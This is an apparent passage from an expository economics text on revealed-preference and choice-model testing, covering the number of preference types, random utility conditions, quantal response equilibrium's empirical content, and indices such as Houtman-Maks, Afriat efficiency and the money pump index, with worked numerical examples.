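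Kalai and colleagues also proved that the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero as N grows. Suppose N − 2 rankings were enough. They show that each ranking can be given a different top option, so at least two options, a and b, are never at the top. Let T be the top options of the rankings that place a above b. We can name a and b so that T contains at most half of the other options. In the rankings that place a above b, an option in T beats a, and in the rest b beats a, so the person can never choose a from a menu that contains b and all of T.

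With 22 options, that rules out choosing a from at least 1,024 menus, and someone choosing at random would almost certainly pick it from at least one of them. Even after allowing for every possible a, b and T, the formula implies that fewer than 21 rankings can explain fewer than one in a hundred billion patterns of choice among 22 options. If two or three rankings are enough to explain a person's choices, that is very unlikely to be luck.

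A high count is harder to interpret, because some simple habits take many rankings to explain. If someone politely takes the second-largest slice of cake, explaining their choices takes three rankings when there are eight slices and four when there are sixteen. If a voter always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale and there are many candidates, it takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings their method finds in these cases don't match any intuitive account of what the person is doing.

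### Counting types of household

Economists have applied the same idea to populations. Crawford and De Rock describe a 1995 study by Gross, who tested whether the consumers in an American survey could all share one utility function and concluded that they could not. But one consumer with unusual tastes is enough to make the group fail this test, even if everyone else has the same tastes. It is more useful to know how many utility functions it takes to explain everyone's choices.

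Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, looked for the smallest number of preference types needed to explain the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. Households belong to the same type if a single utility function can explain all their purchases. The data covered the prices and quantities of six kinds of milk, added up over a month for each household. Because each household contributes only one bundle, 500 utility functions would have explained the data whatever the households had bought. Crawford and Pendakur could not check every possible grouping, so they designed an algorithm that bounds the smallest number of types from above and below. Four or five types were enough to explain all 500 households.

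The problem can be treated as colouring a graph. Each household is a dot, a line joins any two households whose purchases contradict each other, and no two joined dots may share a colour. *What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) shows that the smallest number of colours is the smallest number of groups that removes every contradiction between pairs. This may be fewer than the number of types needed, because the graph doesn't show longer cycles. If three households had each made one of the three purchases in the previous section, no lines would join them, but no single utility function would explain all three purchases.

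Not all five types deserve equal confidence. These are the approximate numbers of households left unexplained as the number of types increases, as reported or implied by Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*:

| Types allowed | Households unexplained | Households added by the last type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
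| 5 | 0 | 8 |

Liang objects that the smallest number of types needed for a perfect fit is very sensitive to mistakes. If someone with one stable preference occasionally slips, it may take several rankings to explain all their choices. Liang instead chooses the number of types k that minimises k + λεₖ, where εₖ is the number of observations that k types leave unexplained. A further type is worth adding only if it explains more than 1/λ additional observations, and Liang sets this threshold to the number of mistakes we should expect. If 2 per cent of the 500 households made a mistake, the threshold is 10 and we keep four types. At 5 per cent we keep three, and at 15 per cent two. Liang proves that this method finds the true number of types in large samples if mistakes are rare enough and the preferences lead to sufficiently different choices. But the number of types it finds depends heavily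 on the error rate, which the researcher has to supply.

I would also be careful about treating five as a small number merely because 500 is a large one.

Two households' choices can contradict each other only if each household could have afforded the other's bundle. If one spent far more on milk than the other, they can share a type whatever they bought.

### Measuring how concentrated the explanations are

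A simple count gives the same weight to a ranking that explains one choice as to one that explains a hundred. Seror's Maximum Rule Concentration Index accounts for how often each explanation is used. It applies to choices between two gambles and replaces rankings with a list of ten simple decision rules, such as comparing the worst payoffs or the most likely ones.

A rule is admissible for a choice if it strictly favours the gamble the person took. An admissible assignment gives every choice one admissible rule. If rule f is assigned to a share s_f of the choices, the Herfindahl index of the assignment is the sum of the squared shares, Σ s_f². The Maximum Rule Concentration Index is the highest Herfindahl index of any admissible assignment. It equals 1 if a single rule explains every choice, and falls as more rules are needed. Its inverse is the "effective number" of rules, so two rules used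 equally often give an index of 0.5 and an effective number of 2.

Suppose Dana makes five choices, and we allow five of the rules: compare the worst payoffs, compare the best payoffs, compare the most likely payoffs, look only at the left option, or look only at the right one. Gambles pay nothing unless the table gives another amount.

| Choice | Left option | Right option | Dana takes | Admissible rules |
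|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 for certain | 80% chance of 70 | left | worst, left |
| 2 | 20% chance of 100, otherwise 10 | 30 for certain | right | worst, likeliest, right |
| 3 | 90% chance of 60 | 40 for certain | left | best, likeliest, left |
| 4 | 25 for certain | 10% chance of 200 | left | worst, likeliest, left |
| 5 | 30 for certain | 70% chance of 50 | right | best, likeliest, right |

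No single rule explains all five choices, but comparing the likeliest payoffs explains four. Choice 1 needs another rule, so the index is (4/5)² + (1/5)² = 0.68, and the effective number of rules is about 1.5. If we remove the likeliest-payoff rule, the index falls to (3/5)² + (2/5)² = 0.52. We get this value if we use the worst payoffs for three choices and the best payoffs for two, or if we just say that Dana looked left three times and right twice.

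The left and right rules guarantee that every choice has an explanation. They also keep the index at or above 0.5, because it is at least α² + (1 − α)² when someone takes the left option in a share α of choices. The effective number of rules therefore can't exceed 2, however erratic the person's choices are.

Seror's main result comes from data on 686 people who each made 500 to 700 choices. Their average index was 0.545, equivalent to about 1.8 rules, and Seror describes the average person as behaving as if choosing between fewer than two rules. But someone who took the left option 65 per cent of the time would score 0.545 from the left and right rules alone. Adding rules to the list never lowers the index, so a high value also depends on which rules the researcher included.

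Seror's permutation test is more informative. It keeps the pairs of gambles fixed, shuffles the person's left and right choices among them, and recalculates the index 500 times. For 64 per cent of people, the real index was significantly higher than the shuffled ones at the 1 per cent level. This is good evidence that their choices depended on the gambles, but weaker evidence that they followed these particular rules, because each person faced only 20 to 28 different problems, 25 times each. Someone who picked an answer to each problem at random and then stuck to it could also have a significantly higher index, because shuffling breaks up the repeated answers.

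### When switching is an explanation

Two discount factors, 0.8 and 0.9, are enough to fit Ana's first three choices. If we say only that she sometimes uses one and sometimes the other, we describe her choices without explaining why they differ. We also can't predict whether she would take 100 now or 115 in a year, because the two values imply opposite choices. The same is true for any later sum between about 111 and 125.

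Suppose instead that Ana uses 0.8 when one of the payments is immediate and 0.9 when both are delayed. The options now determine which value applies, so the account predicts that she will take 100 now over 115 in a year, but prefer 115 in two years to 100 in one. If she doesn't, the account is wrong. The two values and the condition for switching between them together act as a single parameter setting in a wider model, which we can test like any other model.

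We can also test this explanation against others. A present-bias parameter of about 0.89 with a d of 0.9 gives the same answers to all three original questions. But suppose we offer Ana 100 now or 150 in two years. Under the present-bias model, the 150 is worth 108 to her now, so the model predicts that she waits. If we use 0.8 for each year, the 150 is worth 96, and the prediction is that she takes the 100.

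We must be able to observe the cause of a switch separately from the choice. "Ana was feeling impatient" doesn't explain the switch if our only evidence of impatience is that she took the earlier payment. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about a diner who, like the one in the first section, switches dishes when frog's legs are on the menu. They find two rankings an appealing explanation partly because there are only two, but also because it is easy to say when each applies. For the person who takes the second-largest slice of cake, they would rather include the wish not to seem greedy in the description of the options than count rankings.

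Sometimes the data already include the context of each choice. Liang cites a study by Einav and colleagues of people's financial decisions in six areas, in which a common attitude to risk could explain the choices of just over 30 per cent of people across all six. A researcher who knows the area of each decision can give each area its own parameter and check whether it explains further decisions there. Without that information, even perfect data may not reveal the separate preferences. Liang proves that when a person has three or more rankings, there is always another list of rankings, no longer than the true one, that explains the same choices.

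When people are grouped into types, researchers can check whether the types match anything else they know about those people. In *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*, Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer (2024) developed a way to measure how far observable characteristics explain a division into types. Types that are only weakly linked to age or income could still be real, because people can differ in ways that a survey doesn't record.

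A type can be useful even when its cause is unknown, if people keep the same type over time. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, grouped American households by how similarly they appeared to rank different bundles of goods. These groups predicted purchases outside the original data more accurately than groups based on observed characteristics did. A household's type carries over to its next purchase, but Ana's discount factor can change from one choice to the next, so we don't know which one to use unless we know what makes her switch.

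## Models with random choice

Many models give each option a probability instead of predicting a single choice, because people often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Such a model could have produced nearly any choice, so there is little point in checking whether it could have produced a particular one.

The most common model of this type is the logit rule. A person chooses option j from a menu with probability

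P(j) = e^(λuⱼ) / Σₖ e^(λuₖ),

where uⱼ is the utility of option j, the sum runs over every option on the menu, and λ measures how strongly utility affects choice. At λ = 0 the person picks at random, and as λ grows they take the best option more and more reliably. But e raised to any power is positive, so every option has some chance, however bad it is.

Without random choice, no discount factor up to 1 explains why Ana chose 90 in a year over 100 now. With d = 0.9, the 90 is worth 81 to her, 19 less than the 100. If λ is 0.1, the logit rule implies that she chooses the 90 about 13 per cent of the time. The same setting also gives a positive probability to her other three choices, and to the opposite of all four. Every possible data set therefore passes, so the hit rate is always 100 per cent.

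A random-choice model has to explain how often people choose each option. If Ana faced the same choice 100 times and took the worse option 80 times, the logit rule would fit badly, because it never gives the worse of two options more than a 50 per cent chance. Choice frequencies are rationalisable if a single parameter setting gives the right probabilities on every menu. Since researchers observe only a sample of choices, they also have to allow for sampling error.

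The logit rule makes sharp predictions about frequencies. The odds between two options depend only on their own utilities, so they stay the same when the rest of the menu changes. If a commuter chooses route A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, the rule implies that they choose A over C at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. With all three routes open, they must choose A, B and C in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1. Requiring constant odds is often too strict. If B and C share most of their road, opening C should mainly draw people away from B, but the logit rule implies that A and B lose the same proportion of their traffic.

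### Frequencies from a population of rankings

The random utility model replaces the logit formula with any probability distribution over rankings of the options. Each choice follows a ranking drawn from this distribution, which can describe different people or one person's changing moods. The probability that someone chooses x from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else on the menu. The parameter setting is the distribution, and it must be the same for every menu. If it could change from menu to menu, the model could explain any choice frequencies.

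Suppose 100 commuters each have a fixed ranking of three routes, A, B and C. When only A and B are open, 80 of them take A. When only A and C are open, 80 again take A. So 20 rank B above A and 20 rank C above A, and at most 40 prefer another route to A. With all three routes open, at least 60 must therefore take A. If only 50 do, no distribution of rankings explains all three observations.

Block and Marschak worked out conditions of this kind in 1960. Take an option j and a set of other options B, and consider the share of rankings that put j below everything in B and above everything else. We can calculate that share by adding and subtracting choice frequencies. If B contains two options, k and l, the share is

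P(j, without k and l) − P(j, without k) − P(j, without l) + P(j, full menu).

For route A, this is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1, which is impossible because a share can't be negative. In 1978 Falmagne proved the converse, that if we know the frequencies for every menu and none of these expressions is negative, some distribution of rankings produces those frequencies.

McFadden and Richter found a condition that also works when some menus are missing. For any list of menus, repeats allowed, with one option picked from each, the frequencies of those options must not add up to more than the largest number of them that a single ranking would choose. This condition is necessary and sufficient when the set of options is finite, and Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves it in one paragraph. For the choices of A over B, B over C and C over A, the three frequencies can't sum to more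 than 2, because no ranking produces more than two of these choices. Applying the condition to the opposite three choices shows that the first three frequencies can't sum to less than 1.

### Testing the model on consumer surveys

Household surveys usually record different people each year, so researchers can't check whether one household's purchases are consistent over time. Kitamura and Stoye's *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) shows how to test whether the survey data could have come from a population of consistent shoppers.

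The simplest case has two budgets, like the two weeks in the tea and coffee example, where buying more of the dearer drink each week (tea, then coffee) violates GARP. Suppose we survey different shoppers from the same population each week. If 60 per cent buy more tea in the first week and everyone satisfies GARP, at most 40 per cent can buy more coffee in the second. If 50 per cent do, at least 10 per cent of the population must violate GARP, even though we never observed anyone twice.

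With more budgets, the test works as follows:

1. Divide each budget into patches, so that all the bundles in a patch lie on the same side of every other budget. Two bundles in the same patch reveal the same preferences.
2. List every way of picking one patch from each budget without creating a cycle. Each of these is a rational type.
3. Look for a mixture of rational types that reproduces the observed share of shoppers in every patch. If π lists the observed shares and each column of the matrix A describes one type, we need π = Aν, where ν lists the types' shares of the population.
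4. If no mixture fits exactly, measure the distance between π and the closest one that does. Then simulate how large this distance would be if sampling error were the only cause.

In the last step's simulation, the usual method of resampling the data rejects the model too often when the true frequencies are close to the limit of what the model allows. Kitamura and Stoye correct for this by requiring every type to have at least a tiny share of the population.

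They applied the test to 26,341 observations from the UK Family Expenditure Survey between 1975 and 1999, in blocks of seven or eight years and with three to five categories of goods. One block had 336,467 rational types. In most blocks no mixture of types fitted the estimated frequencies exactly, but the failures were never statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.13). *Random Utility Models in the Consumption-Budget Setting* (2026) reformulates the condition in terms of flows through a network.

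I would treat this as fairly weak support for the model. Budgets in nearby years are often so similar that the true shares should add up to only slightly less than 1, so estimates of them will often add up to slightly more. In one case the estimated sum was 1.006. Kitamura and Stoye acknowledge that this raises questions about the test's power. However, the test detected violations reasonably well in their simulations, and another researcher used it to reject a model of household decisions.

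The same method works for any model whose types a researcher can list. *It's complicated* (2026), for instance, uses it to test whether single people and couples have the same underlying preferences.

### Differences between people or difficult comparisons

In the random utility model, each ranking produces definite choices. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, considers populations whose members differ in tastes and also choose noisily. Si calls choice frequencies collectively rationalisable if they are a weighted average of individual choice rules that each fit a given model.

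Si mainly considers simple scalability, a model that includes the logit rule. In this model, the chance that someone takes x over y depends only on the utilities of x and y, rising with the first and falling with the second. So if a person takes x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they take x over z at least as often as they make either of those choices.

In an experiment by Clithero, 84 per cent of people chose KitKat over M&M's and 58 per cent chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61 per cent chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. If everyone had the same tastes, simple scalability would require at least 84 per cent. One possible explanation is that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare, which makes choices between them noisier. But differences in taste can explain the figures just as well, without any noise:

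| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

For three options, Si shows that frequencies are collectively rationalisable by simple scalability exactly when P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) lies between 1 and 2. Random utility has the same condition, and the conditions for the two models differ only when there are seven or more options. For the snacks, the sum is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81.

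The two explanations don't always fit the same data. Suppose people choose x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time, but x over z only 60 per cent of the time. The shares choosing x over y, y over z and z over x add up to 2.2, and differences in taste allow at most 2. A difficult comparison between x and z can explain these choices. If two thirds of people choose x over y, two thirds choose y over z and two thirds choose z over x, three equal groups with different rankings can explain the data, but difficult comparisons can't, because the majority preferences form a cycle.

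Si tested these explanations on data from two experiments. In Clithero's experiment, 31 people each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 responses to each of 4,800 comparisons. The table shows how often each explanation failed on sets of three and five options, and how often it would fail if the frequencies were random numbers between 0 and 1.

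| Explanation | Snacks, sets of 3 | Snacks, sets of 5 | Images, sets of 3 | Images, sets of 5 | Random frequencies, sets of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, equally easy comparisons | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% | 99.998% |
| Same tastes, some harder comparisons | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 88.3% |
| Different tastes, equally easy comparisons | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 95.2% |

A model in which people differ in taste fits both experiments better than one in which comparisons are difficult, even though it would fit fewer sets of random choice frequencies. This is a good reason not to infer from pooled data alone that people find the comparisons difficult.

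But it doesn't show that people have coherent tastes. If all 31 people had tossed a coin for every choice, most of the frequencies would have been fairly close to 50 per cent, and the sum for three snacks would usually have been close to 1.5. Only about one set of three in a thousand would have failed. Frequencies drawn at random would fail much more often, because they wouldn't be averages over many people, which are rarely extreme.

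Better evidence comes from another part of Clithero's experiment, which asked the same people ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Of the 31 people, 26 never changed their answer about either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine of these preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six had the opposite preferences. So at least some of the disagreement came from stable differences in taste.

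### Noisy choices in games

A player's best strategy in a game depends on what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. People in experiments often depart from Nash equilibrium, and in 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a noisy version of it called quantal response equilibrium.

Let π list the probability that each player takes each action, and let uᵢⱼ(π) be player i's expected payoff from action j when the others behave as π describes. Before choosing, player i adds a random error εᵢⱼ to each expected payoff and then takes the action with the highest total. The errors average zero. The probabilities form a quantal response equilibrium if, for every player i and action j,

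πᵢⱼ = the probability that uᵢⱼ(π) + εᵢⱼ is at least uᵢₖ(π) + εᵢₖ for every k.

Each player makes mistakes but responds to how the others actually behave, including their mistakes. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit rule.

Quantal response equilibrium fitted so many experiments that some researchers recommended it as the benchmark in place of Nash equilibrium. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how much a good fit showed. They proved that in any game with finitely many players and actions, any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of errors. This remains true if each player's errors must be independent across actions, or if they can be dependent but must have the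 same distribution for every action.

Their construction for the second case works as follows for a player who has two actions, with expected payoffs of 1 and 0, and takes the worse one 90 per cent of the time. The error for the better action is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. The error for the worse action is the same draw plus 2, minus 20 if the sum is above 10, so that values past 10 wrap around to −10.

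| Error, better action | Error, worse action | Total, better action | Total, worse action | Player takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | −9 | −8 | worse |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | worse |
| 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 | worse |
| 9 | −9 | 10 | −9 | better |

Shifting every point around the circle by the same amount leaves the distribution unchanged, so both errors are uniform between −10 and 10 and average zero. But the worse action gets an extra 2 whenever the draw is 8 or below, which happens 90 per cent of the time. Since 2 is more than the payoff difference of 1, the player takes the worse action in all those cases.

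If the errors run from −κ to κ and the shift is δ, the player takes the worse action with probability 1 − δ/(2κ). The shift must be larger than the payoff difference, and κ must be larger than δ/2. With a shift of 2, the player takes the worse action 99 per cent of the time when κ is 100, and 30 per cent of the time when κ is about 1.43.

The equilibrium condition doesn't restrict behaviour further. A player's expected payoffs depend only on how often the others take each action, and we have observed those frequencies, so we can choose suitable errors for one player at a time. Once we have done this for everyone, each player's behaviour is a noisy best response to the others' behaviour, as the definition requires.

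Independent errors can produce this result only if their distributions differ. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005), which replies to an earlier draft of the theorem, gives an example. The better action has no error. The error for the worse action is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The player again takes the worse action 90 per cent of the time.

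More repetitions of the same game don't help, because the theorem applies to the exact probabilities as well as to estimates of them. It also applies to one person choosing alone. Haile and colleagues point out that if known payoffs don't restrict behaviour, we can't learn anything about unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game. This matters less in the laboratory, where experimenters set the payoffs, than when researchers try to infer people's preferences from their choices.

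Newer models can have the same problem. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that fits any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability, if the researcher can freely choose each player's set of possible beliefs. The model becomes testable if the researcher suitably restricts those sets.

### Restricting the noise

Haile and colleagues argued that a good fit by quantal response equilibrium is informative only if the assumptions about the errors rule out some possible behaviour. They did not conclude that the model is wrong or useless.

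Most applications assume that the errors are independent and identically distributed, a case the theorem doesn't cover. With two actions, this assumption rules out the example above. The difference between two such errors is as likely to be positive as negative, so a player can't take the worse action more than half the time.

The logit version is stricter still. A player with three actions has two free probabilities, which we can plot as a point in a square. As λ varies, the logit equilibria usually trace out only one or a few curves in that square. The restriction is weaker in some games, though. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, the logit version implies that almost nobody takes one of the actions, but it fits nearly any division between the other two, as long as players take the better one at least as often as the worse one. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating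 the range of possible equilibria for each game before interpreting a good fit.

Researchers also weaken the logit version when they estimate the parameter λ separately for each game. The model has sometimes fitted poorly when researchers required the same errors across games. *S Equilibrium* (2023) attributes part of the model's success to researchers choosing the response function after seeing the data, without accounting for how many outcomes the available functions cover.

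Goeree and colleagues take a different approach, placing conditions on the choice probabilities instead of the errors. In a regular quantal response equilibrium:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- If an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player takes it more often.
- Players take better actions more often than worse ones.

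They use a simple game to show how much this rules out. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins 9 if the choices are Up and Left, wins 1 if the choices are Down and Right, and loses 1 otherwise. Column wins 1 whenever Row loses, and loses 1 whenever Row wins.

Up is better for Row if Column plays Left more than a sixth of the time, and Left is better for Column if Row plays Up less than half the time. If Row played Up less than half the time, Column would play Left more than half the time. Up would then be better for Row, who would play it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Row must therefore play Up at least half the time, so Column plays Left at most half the time. Column must also play Left at least a sixth of the time, because otherwise Row would play Down more often than Up. The permitted outcomes cover half of Row's range and a third of Column's,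 or about 16.7 per cent of all possible outcomes.

The model also predicts that Row will play Up more often if the prize of 9 increases. Nash equilibrium predicts no change, and experiments with games of this kind support the regular version. But in this game, the logit rule with a separate λ for each player can produce every outcome in the permitted region, so it rules out no more than the four conditions do.

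The conditions become more restrictive when players have more actions. For one person with fixed payoffs, requiring actions with higher payoffs to be more likely allows one sixth of all possible choice frequencies when there are three actions, and 1/120 when there are five. Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019) prove in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* that this share also shrinks factorially with the number of actions in games.

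Whether players take better actions more often is an empirical question. They will if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the actions' labels doesn't change the errors' joint distribution. But Goeree and colleagues show that this pattern can fail even with fairly ordinary errors. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the first has large errors. A person will sometimes take the first because of a large positive error, but will almost never take the second, because the third is nearly always better. Goeree and colleagues add that they know of no systematic evidence of people behaving this way.

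### Comparing behaviour across games

Another way to make the model testable is to observe the same players in several games and assume that the distribution of errors doesn't depend on the payoffs. Haile and colleagues call this assumption invariance. Without it, we could fit every game by choosing a different error distribution for each one.

Invariance makes the circular errors testable. These errors gave the worse action an advantage of 2 with probability 0.9 and a disadvantage of 18 otherwise. If we keep them and increase the payoff difference from 1 to 1.9, the player should still take the worse action 90 per cent of the time. If we increase it to 2.1, the player should never take it. If the player takes it 60 per cent of the time at a difference of 2.1, these errors can't explain the choices, although other errors might.

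Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that covers all possible error distributions at once. Suppose a player's expected payoffs change from uⱼ to uⱼ′ between two games, and their choice probabilities change from πⱼ to πⱼ′. The model requires

Σⱼ (uⱼ′ − uⱼ)(πⱼ′ − πⱼ) ≥ 0.

On balance, the player must shift towards actions whose expected payoffs have risen. With more than two games and more than two actions, further conditions apply to longer cycles of games, and together the conditions make up a property called cyclic monotonicity. The reasoning is similar to GARP. In each game, the player could have used the pattern of choices from another game, so the pattern they chose must be at least as good once we include the errors. When we add these comparisons around a cycle, the unknown error terms cancel, leaving only payoffs and choice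 probabilities.

Melo and colleagues had 96 students play four card-matching games in which each player had three actions. Only the row player's payoffs differed between the games. The students played both roles, against a new randomly chosen opponent each round. The four games produce 20 cycles for each role, and so 40 inequalities.

When Melo and colleagues pooled all the students, they rejected the model. The test statistic, which measures the size of the violations, was 68.2, well above the 5 per cent critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from choices in the row role. But pooling assumes that everyone has the same distribution of errors. When they tested each student separately, using that student's own behaviour in the opposite role to represent the opponent, they rejected the model for only 29 of the 96.

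A rejection could also mean that one of the test's other assumptions is wrong. Besides invariance, the test assumes that students cared only about their average winnings and that the data came from a single equilibrium. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference to the results.

The 67 students who passed provide only limited evidence for the model. The individual tests check only whether each student responded sensibly to an assumed opponent, so they can't show that the players were in equilibrium. Some students played only two of the four games, which leaves one inequality for each role, and nobody played more than 20 rounds of any game. On average, the estimated frequencies violated 42 per cent of a student's inequalities, but with so few rounds, most students' violations weren't large enough to rule out chance.

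## Measuring how far a model falls short

Researchers measure the size of a failure as well as testing for one, because an exact test does not distinguish someone who makes one mistake in fifty choices from someone who chooses at random. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about how to divide money between three assets. Only 20 satisfied GARP throughout, but most of the others came close.

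Counting contradictions doesn't work well, because a few inconsistent choices can form an enormous number of cycles. The median person's choices contained 10 cycles that GARP forbids, but one person in twenty had about nine million or more.

### Dropping choices

In 1985 Houtman and Maks proposed counting how many choices we would have to drop before a model could explain the rest. Researchers often report the share that remains:

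HM(D) = the largest value of |R| / |D| over all rationalisable subsets R of the data set D,

where |D| is the number of choices in D. If money counts linearly, no discount factor d up to 1 explains more than two of Ana's four choices, so two must go and the index is 0.5. Choice 4 (90 in a year over 100 now) has to go, along with either choice 1 (100 now over 120 in a year) or choice 3 (120 in two years over 100 in one). The index doesn't tell us which of those two was the mistake, if either was.

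Which choices we need to drop also depends on the model class. If we let d go up to 1.2, we need to drop only choice 1. If we keep the cap and add present bias, we need to drop only choice 4. The index is 0.75 in both cases.

With a single numerical parameter, we can find the index by trying one value between each pair of neighbouring bounds. For purchases, the problem is NP-hard. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, made it more manageable by simplifying Afriat's inequalities. They proved that the test depends only on whether each bundle would have cost less than, the same as or more than the one the shopper bought. With K trips, they replace the difference in cost with a number aₖⱼ, which is −1/(K + 1) if bundle j was cheaper on trip k, 0 if it cost the same and K/(K + 1) if it was more expensive. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are utilities U such that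 Uⱼ − Uₖ ≤ aₖⱼ for every j and k.

This works because a single more expensive bundle in a cycle outweighs up to K − 1 cheaper ones, so only the cycles that GARP forbids break the inequalities. A solver can then look for the largest set of trips that satisfies the inequalities. In the tea and coffee example, the other week's bundle was cheaper both times, so each week's utility would have to be at least a third below the other's, which is impossible. Dropping either week removes the contradiction, so the index is 0.5.

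### Weighing the cost of a mistake

The shopper in that example spent 5 each week when the other bundle cost 4. If the other bundle had cost 4.95, the mistake would have been trivial, but the Houtman and Maks index would still be 0.5.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index takes the amounts into account. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and say that trip k reveals a preference for bundle k over bundle j only if

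pₖ·xⱼ ≤ e(pₖ·xₖ),

with a strict preference if the left side is smaller. Lowering e removes comparisons, starting with those where the shopper would have saved least. The index is the highest e at which no violation of GARP remains (or the limit, if there is no highest value). For tea and coffee, both strict comparisons survive until 5e falls to 4, so the index is 0.8. We can read this as the shopper wasting up to 20 per cent of the budget.

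One broken link is enough to break a cycle, so the index can be high even when part of the cycle was a costly mistake. The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, adds up the whole cycle. If trips 1 to n form a cycle, with bundle n + 1 the same as bundle 1, the index is

Σₖ (pₖ·xₖ − pₖ·xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ·xₖ.

If the two weeks' prices kept repeating, a trader could buy each bundle when it cost 4 and sell it to the shopper when they would pay 5. The trader would make 2 on sales of 10, so the index is 20 per cent. The next table varies the cost of the other bundle while the shopper still spends 5 each week.

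| Cost of the other bundle, week 1 and week 2 | Share of choices kept | Efficiency index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 50% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 4 and 4.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 10.5% |
| 4.95 and 4.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 1% |

When there are many cycles, the worst one determines the efficiency index, so a single pair of bad choices can give an otherwise consistent person a low score. The money pump index gives a separate figure for each cycle, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them.

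### Tolerance as a hidden parameter

If we count small failures as passes, the tolerance we allow is another parameter, and loosening it makes the model more flexible.

Ana, for example, answered four questions with two options each, so there are 16 possible patterns of answers. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, we accept a choice whenever the option she took is worth at least 95 per cent as much as the other. The table shows how many of the 16 patterns at least one value of d up to 1 can explain. When there is no tolerance, the count excludes exact ties.

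| Tolerance | Ana's choices explained by one value of d | Patterns explained, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 3 | 8 |
| 14% | 4 | 12 |
| 17% | 4 | 16 |

With a tolerance of 14 per cent, the model explains all of Ana's choices, but it would also explain the choices of three quarters of people who answered by tossing a coin. Even a tolerance of 5 per cent makes a large difference, because at d = 0.8 the two options in each of the first three questions differ in value by only about 4 per cent, so either answer passes.

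The same thing happens with real data. In the experiment with three assets, each asset paid out in one of three possible states of the world. Participants knew that the second state had a probability of one third, but not how the other two states divided the remaining two thirds. *Ever since Ellsberg* compares several classes of utility function, each contained in the one before. Apart from the general class that GARP tests, they are:

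- **Unknown probabilities allowed to matter.** The person treats the two uncertain states alike and never prefers an option that the known probabilities make clearly worse, but may dislike depending on the uncertain states.
- **Equal probabilities.** The person treats all three states as equally likely.
- **Expected utility.** The person also maximises the average utility of the three payoffs.

| Class | Exact pass | Index of 0.95 | Index of 0.90 | Index of 0.85 |
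|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown probabilities may matter | 0.6% | 38.3% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Equal probabilities | 0% | 22.1% | 44.8% | 66.2% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 53.9% |

Expected utility explains none of the participants or more than half of them, depending on the threshold. The threshold can also change which model covers more people. *Ever since Ellsberg* tests a "kinked" model, which can give extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs. At a threshold of 0.8, the kinked model covers 83.1 per cent of people and the equal-probabilities class covers 76.6 per cent. At 0.9, the kinked model covers 39.6 per cent and the equal-probabilities class covers 44.8 per cent.

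Many researchers use a threshold of 0.95, which Varian suggested around 1990, though there is no theoretical reason to prefer it to other values. The threshold is a share of the budget and, unlike a 95 per cent confidence level, implies no particular probability of error.

It is better to base a threshold on something we know about the data. If recorded prices are accurate to within 2 per cent, we can calculate how large a violation those errors could produce and set the threshold there. We could also set it at a loss that people have been shown not to notice, or by how often random choosers reach it on the same budgets, since a score that is hard to reach by luck over 50 choices may be easy to reach over five. Researchers should fix the threshold before seeing the results, and preferably also report the whole distribution of scores.

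### Comparing models person by person

A wider class always scores at least as high as a narrower one, so *Ever since Ellsberg* compares two gaps between scores for each person. The first gap, between a perfect score of 1 and the score of the class that lets unknown probabilities matter, measures behaviour that even this class can't explain. The second is between that class's score and the score for expected utility. The second gap was larger for 80 of the 154 people, so more than half of their departure from expected utility fits some kind of reaction to unknown probabilities. The first gap was larger for the other 74.

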